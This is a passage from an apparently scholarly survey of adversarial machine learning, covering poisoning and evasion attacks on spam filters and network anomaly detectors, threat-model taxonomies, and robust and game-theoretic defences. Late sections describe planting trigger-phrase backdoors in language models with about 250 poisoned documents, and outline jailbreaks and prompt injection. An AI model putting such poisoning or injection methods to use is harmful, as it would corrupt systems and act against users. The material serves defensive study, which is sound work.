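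SpamBayes scores a word by dividing the share of spam that contains it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. It then adjusts the score for rare words and combines the scores of the most informative words in a message. Suppose an inbox has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.1% / (0.1% + 1%), or 0.09, which strongly indicates legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages containing the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68. The same attack only moves the score of a very common word, found in 2,500 legitimate and 1,500 spam messages, from 0.375 to 0.386. The attack therefore mostly affects less common words.

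To reach as many of these as possible, Nelson and colleagues put a 98,568-word dictionary into each message. A list of the 90,000 most frequent words in internet newsgroups worked better because it included slang and misspellings. They tested the attack on a public email collection built around the archive of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages in an inbox of 10,000 (1%), the newsgroup list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

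The 1% figure understates the attacker's contribution because his messages were very long. When the newsgroup attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the entire original inbox, or about 86% of the combined text. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this but noted that the number of messages was easier to see than the number of words.

A smaller attack was enough to block one particular message. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid, and sends the client spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. They tested the attack on 20 legitimate messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words correctly and sent 300 messages, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 messages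 to an inbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tested each new message before the filter learned from it. It trained one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, compared their accuracy on 50 other messages, and repeated this five times with different samples. Adding a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam. The defence failed against the focused attack because that attack targeted a message that had not arrived yet, so the damage did not show up in the 50 test messages.

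They also tried recalculating the filter's thresholds after each retraining, because an attack that raises every score leaves the order of the messages much the same. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but even at 1% poisoning the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure".

### Moving the profile a little at a time

Spam filters get labels from their users, but an anomaly detector on a busy network usually has none and treats most of what it sees as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson, Huang and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitored traffic volumes across a backbone network, the long-distance links that connect smaller networks. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few of these directions account for most of the variation. The detector treated variation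 along these few directions as normal and raised an alarm when a measurement lay too far from them.

A hypothetical network with two links shows how an attacker could exploit this. Traffic usually rises and falls by the same amount on both links, so the measurements scatter along a diagonal line, with a standard deviation of 10 units along it and 2 units across it. The detector raises an alarm for any measurement more than three standard deviations, or 6 units, from the line. A flood of traffic on the first link alone triggers the alarm once it exceeds about 8.5 units.

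Weeks before his flood, the attacker starts sending useless traffic over the first link, varying it at random with a standard deviation of 10 units. When the detector retrains, the line of greatest variation turns towards the first link, from 45 degrees to about 22. The scatter around the line also grows, which raises the alarm distance to about 17 units. A flood on the first link now has to exceed 46 units to set off the alarm.

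If the detector throws out suspicious measurements before retraining, it will discard much of this useless traffic. The attacker can avoid this by starting with very little and adding more each week, so that each week's profile has already shifted enough to accept the next week's traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the boiling frog attack. Their defence, ANTIDOTE, looked for the directions with the greatest spread using a median-based measure instead of the variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. If the deviations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean of their squares is 11. Changing the 5 to 50 raises it to 506, but the median deviation stays at 3. ANTIDOTE also set its alarm threshold in a similarly cautious way. Poisoning badly distorted the original detector but had little effect on ANTIDOTE.

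In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far an attacker can push a simpler detector. It represents each message as a point and accepts any point within a distance r of the average of the earlier ones. The attacker wants to move the accepted region until it includes a particular attack. The best strategy is to keep sending messages at the edge of the region, in the direction of that attack.

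If a detector of radius r starts with n messages and keeps every new one, the first attack message moves the average by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i messages, the total is about r × ln(1 + i/n). When n is 1,000, moving the average by two radii takes about 6,400 messages, and moving it by five takes about 147,000. A detector that discards a random old message for each new one adapts better to real changes in traffic, but each attack message moves its average by about r/1,000 no matter how many came before, so moving it by five radii takes only about 5,000 messages.

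These figures are for an attacker who sends all the traffic. If he sends only a share ν and the rest stays around the original average, the legitimate messages pull the average back more strongly the farther he moves it, and it settles about r × ν/(1 − ν) from where it started. With 10% of the traffic he can move it 0.11 radii, and he needs half the traffic to move it a whole radius. Kloft and Laskov's experiments on real web traffic and exploits closely matched their calculated limits.

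### How much damage is unavoidable

The expression ν/(1 − ν) also gives the limit that Kearns and Li found in 1988. If an adversary controls a share β of the training examples and can choose both their content and their labels, no learning program can guarantee an error rate below β/(1 − β).

Suppose that 1,000 honest training messages include 100 newsletters, and that newsletters are spam. The attacker adds 100 newsletters labelled legitimate, so the program now has 100 with each label. It would have the same data if newsletters were legitimate and the attacker had labelled his 100 as spam. Whichever rule the program adopts may therefore be wrong about every newsletter, which is 10% of the honest mail. The attacker supplied 100 of the 1,100 messages, or 9.1% (0.1/1.1).

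By the same formula, an attacker with 1% of the training data can force an error rate of about 1%. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when an attacker controlled that share, even though the attacker could not choose the labels. Kearns and Li's limit is the minimum damage a worst-case attacker can guarantee, and a filter not designed to resist poisoning can suffer far more.

### Calculating the worst training example

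Nelson and colleagues could choose their attack messages by reasoning about SpamBayes, because adding a word to the attack affects only that word's score. In most learning programs, the effects of a change are harder to separate. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used a computer to search for the most harmful training example.

A support vector machine is a classifier that puts its boundary where it leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. Only the training examples at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of it affect the result. The usual loss for such a classifier, the hinge loss, is 0 for an example that is clearly on the correct side and grows steadily as the example moves towards and past the boundary. The attacker wants to find the point x that, when added to the training set with a fixed false label, gives the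 highest total loss on a separate set of examples:

L(x) = sum over the separate examples k of max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

Here yₖ is the correct label of example k, +1 or −1, and f is the score given by the classifier after training on the poisoned data. This problem is harder than evasion, where f stays fixed, because moving x changes the training set and therefore the whole boundary. Biggio and colleagues showed that the boundary shifts smoothly as x moves a little, as long as the same training examples continue to determine it, so they could calculate the gradient. Their program copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label, then repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that raises the loss most and retrains the classifier.

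They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, with 100 training examples, 500 examples for calculating the attack and about 2,000 test pictures per digit. The classifier had to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they showed, a single poisoned picture raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a larger increase than a randomly chosen picture with a false label caused. The attack changed the pictures themselves, for instance by straightening the lower part of the 7 until it looked more like a 1. Results varied widely between runs, partly because the training sets were so small.

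The attacker in these experiments knew all the training data, though Biggio and colleagues thought he could use similar data instead. He also chose the label of the data he added. They called this an important practical limitation, because a spam filter gets its labels from its users.

### Percentages and counts

The usual objection to this research was that hardly anyone outside it seemed to be poisoning detectors. In 2006 Newsome and colleagues noted that no automatic worm-signature system was yet in wide use, so nobody had a reason to attack one. In February of that year, Virus Bulletin (2006), a magazine about malicious software, published an article by Graham-Cumming on whether "Bayesian poisoning" existed at all. A spammer gains little from a dictionary attack unless the victim turns off his filter in annoyance, and 90,000-word emails are easy to notice. The lack of known cases is weaker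 evidence that slow attacks were rare, since the owner of a slowly poisoned detector may notice only that it misses things. Documented poisoning of services in use came later.

The objection is harder to make about language models, because developers train them on large amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond to a filter's weights. They added training documents in which a short trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. This planted a backdoor, so that the model behaved normally until the phrase appeared in its input and then produced gibberish. A hundred documents did not reliably work, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest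 model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. That share is far smaller than in the early experiments, but the number of documents is only about two and a half times the 101 messages that disabled SpamBayes. The attacks also had different aims. The dictionary attack had to outweigh legitimate mail to change how the filter treated ordinary words, while a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else has no competing examples.

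The five-word spam filter gives a rough analogy. An attacker needs about 170 spam messages containing "meeting" to cancel the word's −1.5 weight if the filter has trained on 1,000 messages of each class, and about 170,000 if it has trained on a million of each. But if a word has never appeared in legitimate mail, and the filter treats it as having appeared there once, 250 spam messages containing it give it a weight of about 5.5 in either case. Language models do not count words this way, and Souly and colleagues did not claim that their result would hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

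## The first threat models

Most early papers on evasion and poisoning studied one attack on one kind of detector, and each made its own assumptions about the attacker. That made it hard to compare results or see which kinds of attack nobody had tried. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a common classification of attacks on learning systems, and expanded it in 2010. It became the basis of the field's threat models, which are statements of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

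### Three axes

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and exploit mistakes the trained classifier already makes. Later researchers mostly call these "poisoning" and "evasion", although "exploratory" is a little broader because it also covers test messages sent only to learn about a filter.

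The second axis is the security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the classifier, which is a false negative. An availability attack stops people from using the system normally. In 2006 this meant causing so many false negatives and false positives that the system became unusable, but in the 2010 version Barreno and colleagues tied it mainly to false positives, such as legitimate mail in the spam folder.

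The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, where any input from a broad class will do. An attack can take either value on each of the three axes, so there are at least eight kinds.

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, integrity | Search for a disguise that gets one chosen advertisement past a filter | Alter many advertisements and send whichever get through |
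| Exploratory, availability | Send spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and angry replies bury his real mail | Do the same to many people in an organisation |
| Causative, integrity | Add useless traffic on one link for weeks so that a later flood there raises no alarm | Plant meaningless strings in a worm so that the signature misses later copies |
| Causative, availability | Send spam containing a rival's name so that the filter blocks his bid | Send spam containing a whole dictionary so that the filter blocks ordinary mail |

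Barreno and colleagues invented the example of the forged sender. They found few real attacks of this kind on learning systems, and suspected that there are easier ways to cause a denial of service without touching the training data. They also suggested that an attacker could fake intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer, so that an automatic defence blocks that computer, or send a filter so many pictures that reading them delays the mail.

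Barreno and his co-workers also used the classification to look for neglected kinds of attack, as he explained in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008). Spammers and researchers had mostly worked on exploratory integrity attacks. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes and its targeted version came from one of the less-studied categories, causative availability attacks.

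### What the attacker can change and know

The three axes barely describe how much an attacker can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with the later NIST guide, filled much of this gap by distinguishing two models of the attacker's power. In the insertion model, the attacker has full control of a small number of data points, like a spammer who can write anything but can send only a limited number of messages. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited degree. For example, someone adding traffic to a network has only limited influence on each measurement, because it also includes other people's traffic.

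The application also limits the attacker. A spammer chooses the text of his message but not its exact route, its arrival time, the information that mail servers add on the way, or the label it gets. Huang and colleagues thought that users would be hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate, but might well mark a strange-looking message as spam. This is why the Berkeley group attacked SpamBayes by making it block legitimate mail. The assumption fails on webmail services, where many account holders may be spammers who mislabel messages on purpose.

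One early threat model treated the attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data separately. It followed Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Designers should therefore assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and be cautious about relying on secret features. Keeping the data secret is more realistic, though an attacker may still know roughly what it looks like. Assuming the attacker knows too much can also make a usable system look hopeless.

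One study of attacks on a detector of unusual network traffic compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first added useless traffic at random, the second could see the current traffic on the link he was using, and the third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know as much as the third, but he served as a worst case. The detector normally missed 3.67% of floods, but it missed 28% when the second attacker's useless traffic raised the average load by 10%.

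Huang and colleagues also added privacy to the list of violations. An attacker may use a classifier's outputs to work out confidential information about its training data. For example, if a company trains a shared filter on its employees' mail and an outsider finds that the name of a small competitor strongly indicates legitimate mail, he could guess that the company is discussing a takeover. Huang and colleagues recommended differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect what a system releases.

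### Calculating a limit or simulating an attack

Labels and lists of assumptions don't say how much damage an attack does. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues listed measuring it among the open problems, and made a start with the kind of detector that Kloft and Laskov later studied, built around an average and a fixed radius. The attacker wants to move the average by D radii and has T rounds of retraining in which to do it. If he supplies all the data, he needs at least

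((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1) points.

To move the average five radii, an attacker needs 3,125 points over six rounds, about 200 over ten, and about 55 with unlimited time. The detector keeps all its data, so points added early make the average harder to move later, and an attacker with fewer rounds needs many more points to overcome this.

*A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (2009) turned this kind of calculation into a general procedure. The analyst specifies the learning system and the attacker's constraints exactly, computes the best possible attack, and derives an upper limit on its effect. Laskov and Kloft tried the procedure on a detector of the same type, and the limits proved tight. Such a limit covers every attack the constraints allow, including ones nobody has thought of. But it requires a complete mathematical description of the system and the attacker,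 which is hard to write for a real spam filter.

A group at the University of Cagliari simulated attacks instead. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, asked designers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and then to work out the strategy that serves the goal best within those limits. In their spam example, the attacker wants as much spam as possible delivered, knows every weight, and can add or disguise up to n words in each message. If xᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is absent, and wᵢ is its weight, the attack on message x is an optimisation problem:

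choose x′ to minimise the sum of wᵢx′ᵢ, while the number of words that differ between x and x′ is at most n.

The solution is simple because each word affects the score separately. The attacker goes through the words in decreasing order of absolute weight. He removes each spam word that is present and adds each good word that is absent, until he has made n changes. On the five-word filter, "free pills" scores 5.0. If he can make one change, he disguises "pills" and the score falls to 2.0. If he can make two, he also adds "thesis", the score falls to −0.5, and the filter delivers the message.

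### Security evaluation curves

Repeating the attack for larger values of n and plotting the filter's performance against n gives a security evaluation curve. Suppose a company is choosing between two filters that both block 1% of legitimate mail. Filter A catches 98 of 100 test spam messages and filter B catches 95. Filter A relies heavily on a few words, so the best good word lowers a message's score by 4, the next by 3 and the third by 2. In filter B, every good word lowers the score by 1. Of the spam that A catches, 28 messages score 3, 40 score 6 and 30 score 8. Of the spam that B catches, 10 messages score 2.5, 25 score 4.5 and 60 score 6.5. Both filters deliver anything that scores 0 or less, and the spammer only adds words.

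| Good words added to each message | Spam caught by filter A | Spam caught by filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 95 |
| 1 | 70 | 95 |
| 2 | 30 | 95 |
| 3 | 0 | 85 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary accuracy test covers only the first row, so it favours filter A. With a single added word, B is far ahead. Filter A is still better if almost nobody attacks it, but B catches more spam overall if spammers add the two best words to more than about 4% of their messages. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter had shown a similar reversal.

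Biggio, Fumera and Roli trained spam filters on 10,000 real messages and tested them on the next 10,000. They compared support vector machines with logistic regression, the same kind of model as maximum entropy, using between 1,000 and 20,000 words. All eight filters performed about equally well without an attack. Changing 30 to 50 words per message got all the spam past any of them, but their performance fell at very different rates as more words were changed. Logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best at every strength of attack, and a designer could choose it without losing accuracy on ordinary mail.

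In their test of an intrusion detector, the more secure design did turn out slightly less accurate when there was no attack. The detector learned what normal web traffic looks like from 20,000 packets, and the attacker added packets that contained the same number of each byte value as real intrusions. Such packets can be harmless, since shuffling an intrusion's bytes disables it without changing these counts. The designer had to choose how closely the detector's boundary should follow individual training examples. A closer fit was slightly more accurate without poisoning, but became less accurate than a looser fit when only about 1% of the training data was poisoned. The looser fit's accuracy hardly changed until the attacker supplied more than 30% of the data. A detector that fits each training packet closely also accepts whatever lies near a poisoned one, including the intrusion that the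 poisoned packet imitates.

The same method showed that an impostor could sometimes pass an identity check combining a face and a fingerprint by faking only one of them, contrary to the common belief that both were necessary. Biggio, Fumera and Roli took a system set to accept one impostor in 1,000 and gave each impostor a perfect copy of one trait. The system then accepted about 10% of those with a fake face and about 70% of those with a fake fingerprint. The researchers acknowledged that assuming perfect copies might be too pessimistic, since real fakes are usually imperfect.

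All these tests are limited because each curve covers only the attack the tester simulated. Barreno and colleagues had warned in 2006 that measuring algorithms against particular attacks would start an arms race, as adversaries came up with attacks the evaluation had not included. Biggio, Fumera and Roli conceded that their results depended on the data used and that their method gave only general guidance on how to simulate an attack.

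### Reactive and proactive defence

Image spam is an example of what the Cagliari group called a reactive arms race, because at each step the defenders studied attacks that had already reached people's inboxes. When spammers used visual noise to defeat the programs that read text in pictures, developers trained classifiers on the pictures' visual properties. According to Biggio and Roli, image spam has since declined, but spammers have kept finding new tricks.

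In a proactive arms race, the designer models likely attackers before releasing the system, simulates their attacks, adds countermeasures where the damage is serious, and repeats the process. Dalvi and colleagues had done this in 2004 for one kind of spammer. Biggio, Fumera and Roli expected the approach to slow each step of the race, though they did not claim it would end it. Attackers would need more time and skill to find a weakness, so the system would stay secure for longer with less supervision.

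Preparing for attacks in advance takes effort and often reduces accuracy. Barreno and colleagues thought that making an algorithm more robust against the worst case would generally make it less effective on average. A later survey, *SoK* (2016), described the tension between accuracy and resistance to attack as possibly unavoidable. A designer also has to decide which attacks are likely enough to prepare for. A developer who simulated only changes to words in 2004 would not have been ready for image spam.

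### How later attacks fit

Biggio and Roli later wrote the Cagliari method as a single formula, in which the attacker picks, from the changes available, the one that best serves the attacker's goal given what the attacker knows. The formula covers evasion and poisoning, and it also suits the small image changes that fool neural networks, which must stay within a maximum distance from the original picture. Backdoors planted during training are causative integrity attacks, and copying a model by querying it is an exploratory privacy attack. Biggio and Roli's table of known attacks lists no privacy attacks that use training data, although Huang and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker might tamper with training data to make a system reveal other people's records.

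For systems with more than two classes, threat models also had to distinguish an attacker who wants a stop sign recognised as a speed-limit sign in particular from one who wants it recognised as anything except a stop sign. Some papers on neural networks called the first kind of attack "targeted", a word that Barreno and colleagues had used for attacks on a particular input. To avoid confusion, Biggio and Roli called the two kinds error-specific and error-generic.

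The framework works less well when there is no natural limit on the change. Image spam was an early example. Turning a 100-word advertisement into a picture removes all 100 words, far more than it took to defeat every filter in the Cagliari test, yet the reader sees the same advertisement and the spammer loses little. The number of changed words was a reasonable measure of the spammer's sacrifice only while he kept sending text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. There may be no original input to measure from, because the attacker can write the whole prompt from scratch. A tester can still plot the success rate against the number of attempts or the time spent, but those measure effort and don't define which inputs are permitted.

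Prompt injection also fits the three axes badly, because the type of violation depends on the injected instruction. In this attack, someone places text in a language model's input, for instance on a web page that the model reads, and the model follows it against the user's wishes. The attack is exploratory, since it does not alter training. An instruction to forward private mail violates privacy, an instruction to refuse every request violates availability, and an instruction to recommend a fraudulent shop looks most like an integrity violation, although no classifier produces a false negative. The 2025 NIST guide adds a misuse category for generative models, which covers many jailbreaks.

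Huang and colleagues' insertion model comes closest to describing prompt injection, because it gives the attacker complete control over a small part of the data. They counted whole data points, but an injected instruction is part of a single input, mixed with text that the language model should obey. For such attacks, the size of the change matters less than which parts of the input an attacker can write and what the language model can do when it reads them.

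## Modelling attack and defence as a game or a worst case

A security evaluation curve shows how well a trained classifier performs under a simulated attack. Between 2002 and 2012, several groups tried to include the attack in training, so that the classifier's weights would account for an opponent. Some used robust optimisation to look for the weights that perform best under the most damaging change the opponent is allowed to make. Others used game theory to model the opponent's own gains and losses and work out what he would do.

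### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training reduces the loss on the examples as they are. Robust optimisation reduces the loss on the examples as an opponent might leave them:

choose the weights to minimise the sum, over all training examples, of the largest loss that a permitted change to the example can cause.

This is a minimax problem, because it minimises a maximum. The first minimax classifiers were designed more for uncertain data than for adversaries. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes two of them. The minimax probability machine, which Lanckriet and colleagues published in 2002, uses only the average and spread of each class, and minimises the highest error rate that any data with those averages and spreads could produce. Geometrically, it grows an ellipse around the centre of each class until the two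 touch, and draws the boundary between them at that point. In 2003, El Ghaoui and colleagues assumed that each measurement lies in a known interval, so each training example becomes a box, and the classifier minimises the worst loss over the boxes.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, considered features that disappear after training, such as camera pixels that die or a word like "hurricane" that marks spam for one season and then drops out of use. They assumed that an opponent could delete up to K features from each example, choosing different ones each time.

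Suppose two spam filters look for the same four words, add up the weights of those they find, and mark any message scoring above 0 as spam. The concentrated filter has weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and the spread filter has (1, 1, 1, 1), so a message containing all four words scores 4 on both. If the spammer deletes the word with the highest weight, the message scores 0 on the concentrated filter and passes, but it scores 3 on the spread filter and is caught. The spammer has to delete all four words to get past the spread filter.

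Ordinary training with the hinge loss has no reason to prefer either filter on this message, because the loss is 0 for both. Globerson and Roweis replaced it with

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s),

where y is the correct label (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate), w·x is the score, and s is the sum of the K features' contributions that do most to put the message on its correct side. For K = 1, the loss is 1 − 4 + 4 = 1 for the concentrated filter and still 0 for the spread one. Finding the worst deletion for fixed weights only takes sorting, but it changes whenever the weights change. Globerson and Roweis therefore rewrote the whole task as one quadratic program, a standard type of problem for which software can find the best solution.

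They tested the method on pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, with 50 training pictures of each digit. As they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test pictures, its error rate rose more slowly than that of a support vector machine. But they deleted the pixels at random, so the test measured resistance to damage and not to an opponent. They also chose K using other pictures with the same number of missing pixels, which a real designer would not know. On a public spam collection, their filter beat the support vector machine even when they deleted nothing, possibly because, with only 50 training messages each, the support vector machine fitted its messages too closely. On mail from one researcher's own inbox, the advantage ended at about 20 deleted words, when both filters did no better than giving every message the more common label.

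Deleting the same K features from every message would be a weaker attack, but Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to train against it in general. The choice of which features to delete would depend on all the messages together, so sorting would no longer find them.

Treating all features as equally easy to remove is crude. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, gave each feature a value, such as the price of a medical test, and let the opponent delete any set of features up to a total value. Written out directly, the training problem needs a separate constraint for every such set. With 100 equally valuable features and up to 10 deletions, that is more than 17 trillion constraints per training example. They found a compact version that is exact when every feature has a value of 0 or 1 and approximate otherwise. They also capped the largest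 weight, since the usual penalty on squared weights can still leave most of the weight on one very informative feature. They reported considerably better results than Globerson and Roweis. Teo and colleagues had already extended the approach in 2007 from deletion to other changes that should not affect the label, such as slightly altering an image.

### The worst-case margin

For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the exact damage that a small change can do. The classifier scores an input x as w·x + b, where b is a constant. Multiplying the score by the correct label y gives the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. If an attacker adds a change δ to the input, the margin becomes

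y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

Only the last term depends on the attacker, and he wants it to be as negative as possible. If he can move each feature by at most ε, he moves every one by the full ε against its weight, and the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If he has a total of ε to divide among the features, he spends it all on the one with the largest weight. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of δ, he changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the margin falls by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight list. In each case

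worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is a norm, or measure of size, of the weights. Which norm depends on how the attacker's limit measures the change. With ε = 1, the two filters give the four-word message these scores after the worst permitted change:

| Limit on the change | Norm of the weights | Concentrated filter | Spread filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes add up to at most 1 | Largest weight | 0 | 3 |
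| Euclidean length at most 1 | Root of the sum of squares | 0 | 2 |
| Each feature changes by at most 1 | Sum of absolute weights | 0 | 0 |

Spreading a classifier's weights across many features defends well against an attacker who can change a few features a lot, but it gives no protection against one who can change every feature a little.

Machine learning researchers already had another reason to penalise large weights. Regularisation adds such a penalty to the training loss so that the classifier does not fit accidents of its training data too closely. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the two practices can be exactly the same. Minimising

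c‖w‖ + the sum of the hinge losses

gives the same classifier as minimising the worst total hinge loss, with no penalty, when an opponent can disturb the training inputs by a combined amount of c.

The equivalence requires that no linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, so that at least one example is always misclassified. Suppose the spread filter gives a spam message a score of −0.5, so that its hinge loss is 1.5. An opponent with a Euclidean budget of 1 can lower the score by 2, which raises the loss to 3.5. If he uses the budget on a spam message that scores 4, its score falls to 2 and its loss stays at 0. He can do the most damage, exactly c‖w‖, by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, and dividing the budget would not increase it. If the classifier got every example right, part of the disturbance could reduce the margins without raising the loss, and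 the penalty would overstate the damage.

Ordinary regularised classifiers are therefore already robust in a sense, but only against a weak opponent, whose budget c is shared across the whole training set. Xu and colleagues pointed out that defending against an opponent who could move each of m examples by c might require a penalty up to m times as heavy, which they considered too conservative for ordinary noise. A spammer, though, does alter all his messages. They mainly wanted to explain why regularised classifiers work well on new data, which they attributed to new data looking like a slightly disturbed copy of the training data. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gave a counterexample to another theorem in Xu and colleagues' paper, about classifiers that work on transformed inputs. The equivalence for linear classifiers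 does not depend on that theorem.

### Leaders, followers and simultaneous moves

A worst-case opponent will do anything that hurts the classifier, even if he loses a lot by it, but a real spammer weighs what he loses by disguising a message. In a hypothetical game, a filter's owner chooses between a concentrated filter and a spread one, and a spammer chooses between plain and disguised messages. The spammer sends 100 messages, and each disguised message that gets through earns him half as much as a plain one.

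| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated filter | 98 caught, spammer earns 2 | 40 caught, spammer earns 30 |
| Spread filter | 95 caught, spammer earns 5 | 92 caught, spammer earns 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. The game in this table has none unless the players choose at random. Against plain spam, the owner prefers the concentrated filter. The spammer responds with disguises, the owner switches to the spread filter, and the spammer then does better with plain spam again. The players in Dalvi and colleagues' game cycled through their choices in much the same way.

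In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice first, and the follower sees it before responding. If the owner leads, he picks the spread filter, the spammer sends plain messages, and the filter catches 95. If the spammer leads, he disguises his messages and earns 4, because the owner would answer plain messages with the concentrated filter, leaving the spammer only 2. The order of moves changes the outcome, so a modeller has to decide which order is realistic.

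In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton model spam filtering as a game in which the spammer moves first. He alters the features of his spam, and the filter's owner sees the altered mail and responds with the filter that minimizes the loss from errors. A message that gets through earns the spammer 1 if it is unaltered, and less the more he has altered it. The best alteration depends on the owner's response, and no formula gives it. Kantarcioglu and colleagues therefore estimated the profit from each alteration by random sampling and searched for the best with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse step to avoid getting stuck.

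The experiment used artificial data with six features. When altering messages carried no penalty and the filter's owner weighted both kinds of error equally, the share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%. When blocking a legitimate message was penalised ten times as heavily as missing spam, that share rose from 61% to 98%, and the filter passed nearly everything. Even a moderate penalty for alterations removed almost all of the spammer's gain. With both errors weighted equally, the average profit per message rose only from 0.193 to 0.204.

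Kantarcioglu and colleagues concluded that designers should look for features that are hard to fake, such as the sender's network address, instead of repeatedly adjusting a filter that relies on words. Their simulation supports this only for simple data, since it allowed only linear changes within a limited range and did not test real mail.

### Prediction games on real mail

In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) modelled both sides as moving at once and gave conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because, if there are two equilibria, the filter's owner may prepare for one while the spammer plays the other, and both may do badly. The mathematician Christian Kanzow then found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 paper he co-wrote gave a new proof.

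In the 2012 game, the owner chooses weights to reduce the loss on altered training mail, plus a penalty on large weights. The other player represents all senders, honest or not. This player wants messages classified as legitimate and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of each alteration. The proof requires both losses to be smooth and to curve in the same way, and the two penalties together to be strong enough. In the version based on logistic regression, with all messages counting equally, the penalties are strong enough if their strengths multiply to at least 1, so a weaker penalty on alterations requires a stronger one on weights. In tests, the program still found the same equilibrium from different starting points when the product was as low as a quarter. When it was much lower, some runs failed to settle or moved towards different equilibria.

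Brückner and colleagues trained their filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages at a time, drawn from four collections. They reported the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that is flagged, and is 1 for a perfect filter. On mail from an email provider, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 and the equilibrium filter 0.924 when the senders changed nothing. When the senders played their equilibrium strategy, logistic regression fell to 0.912 and the equilibrium filter scored 0.925. This second comparison favours the equilibrium filter because the simulated senders followed the model's assumptions exactly.

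A fairer test used later mail that real people had sent. Brückner and colleagues divided each collection's later mail into 20 consecutive periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. The equilibrium version of the support vector machine was significantly better than the ordinary version in 65 and worse in 2. It also beat a worst-case filter trained against the deletion of up to 25 words per spam message, by 57 to 3. That worst-case filter did not beat the ordinary support vector machine either, with 20 wins and 30 losses. The equilibrium filters had little advantage on a collection that covered only a few months. The results show that these filters held up better over time, but they don't establish the cause, since mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters.

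The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and one of the two methods for finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. The deletion-proof classifier was also hard to scale, because its optimization problem had roughly as many variables as the number of messages multiplied by the number of words. Globerson and Roweis considered it practical for about a thousand of each, but commercial filters had far more mail than that.

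### What the designer has to know

The spammer's costs were a harder problem than computing time. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate how reluctant senders were to alter their mail by tuning that penalty on the most recent training messages. The penalty made almost no difference on those messages but affected results on later mail, so they fixed it at a value that had generally worked well. Their theory also assumes that each player knows the other's costs exactly. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues later called this assumption unrealistic in security. In their method, the filter's owner uses probabilities to describe the attacker's costs and beliefs, simulates many possible attackers, and weighs each disguise by how often it appears in the simulations.

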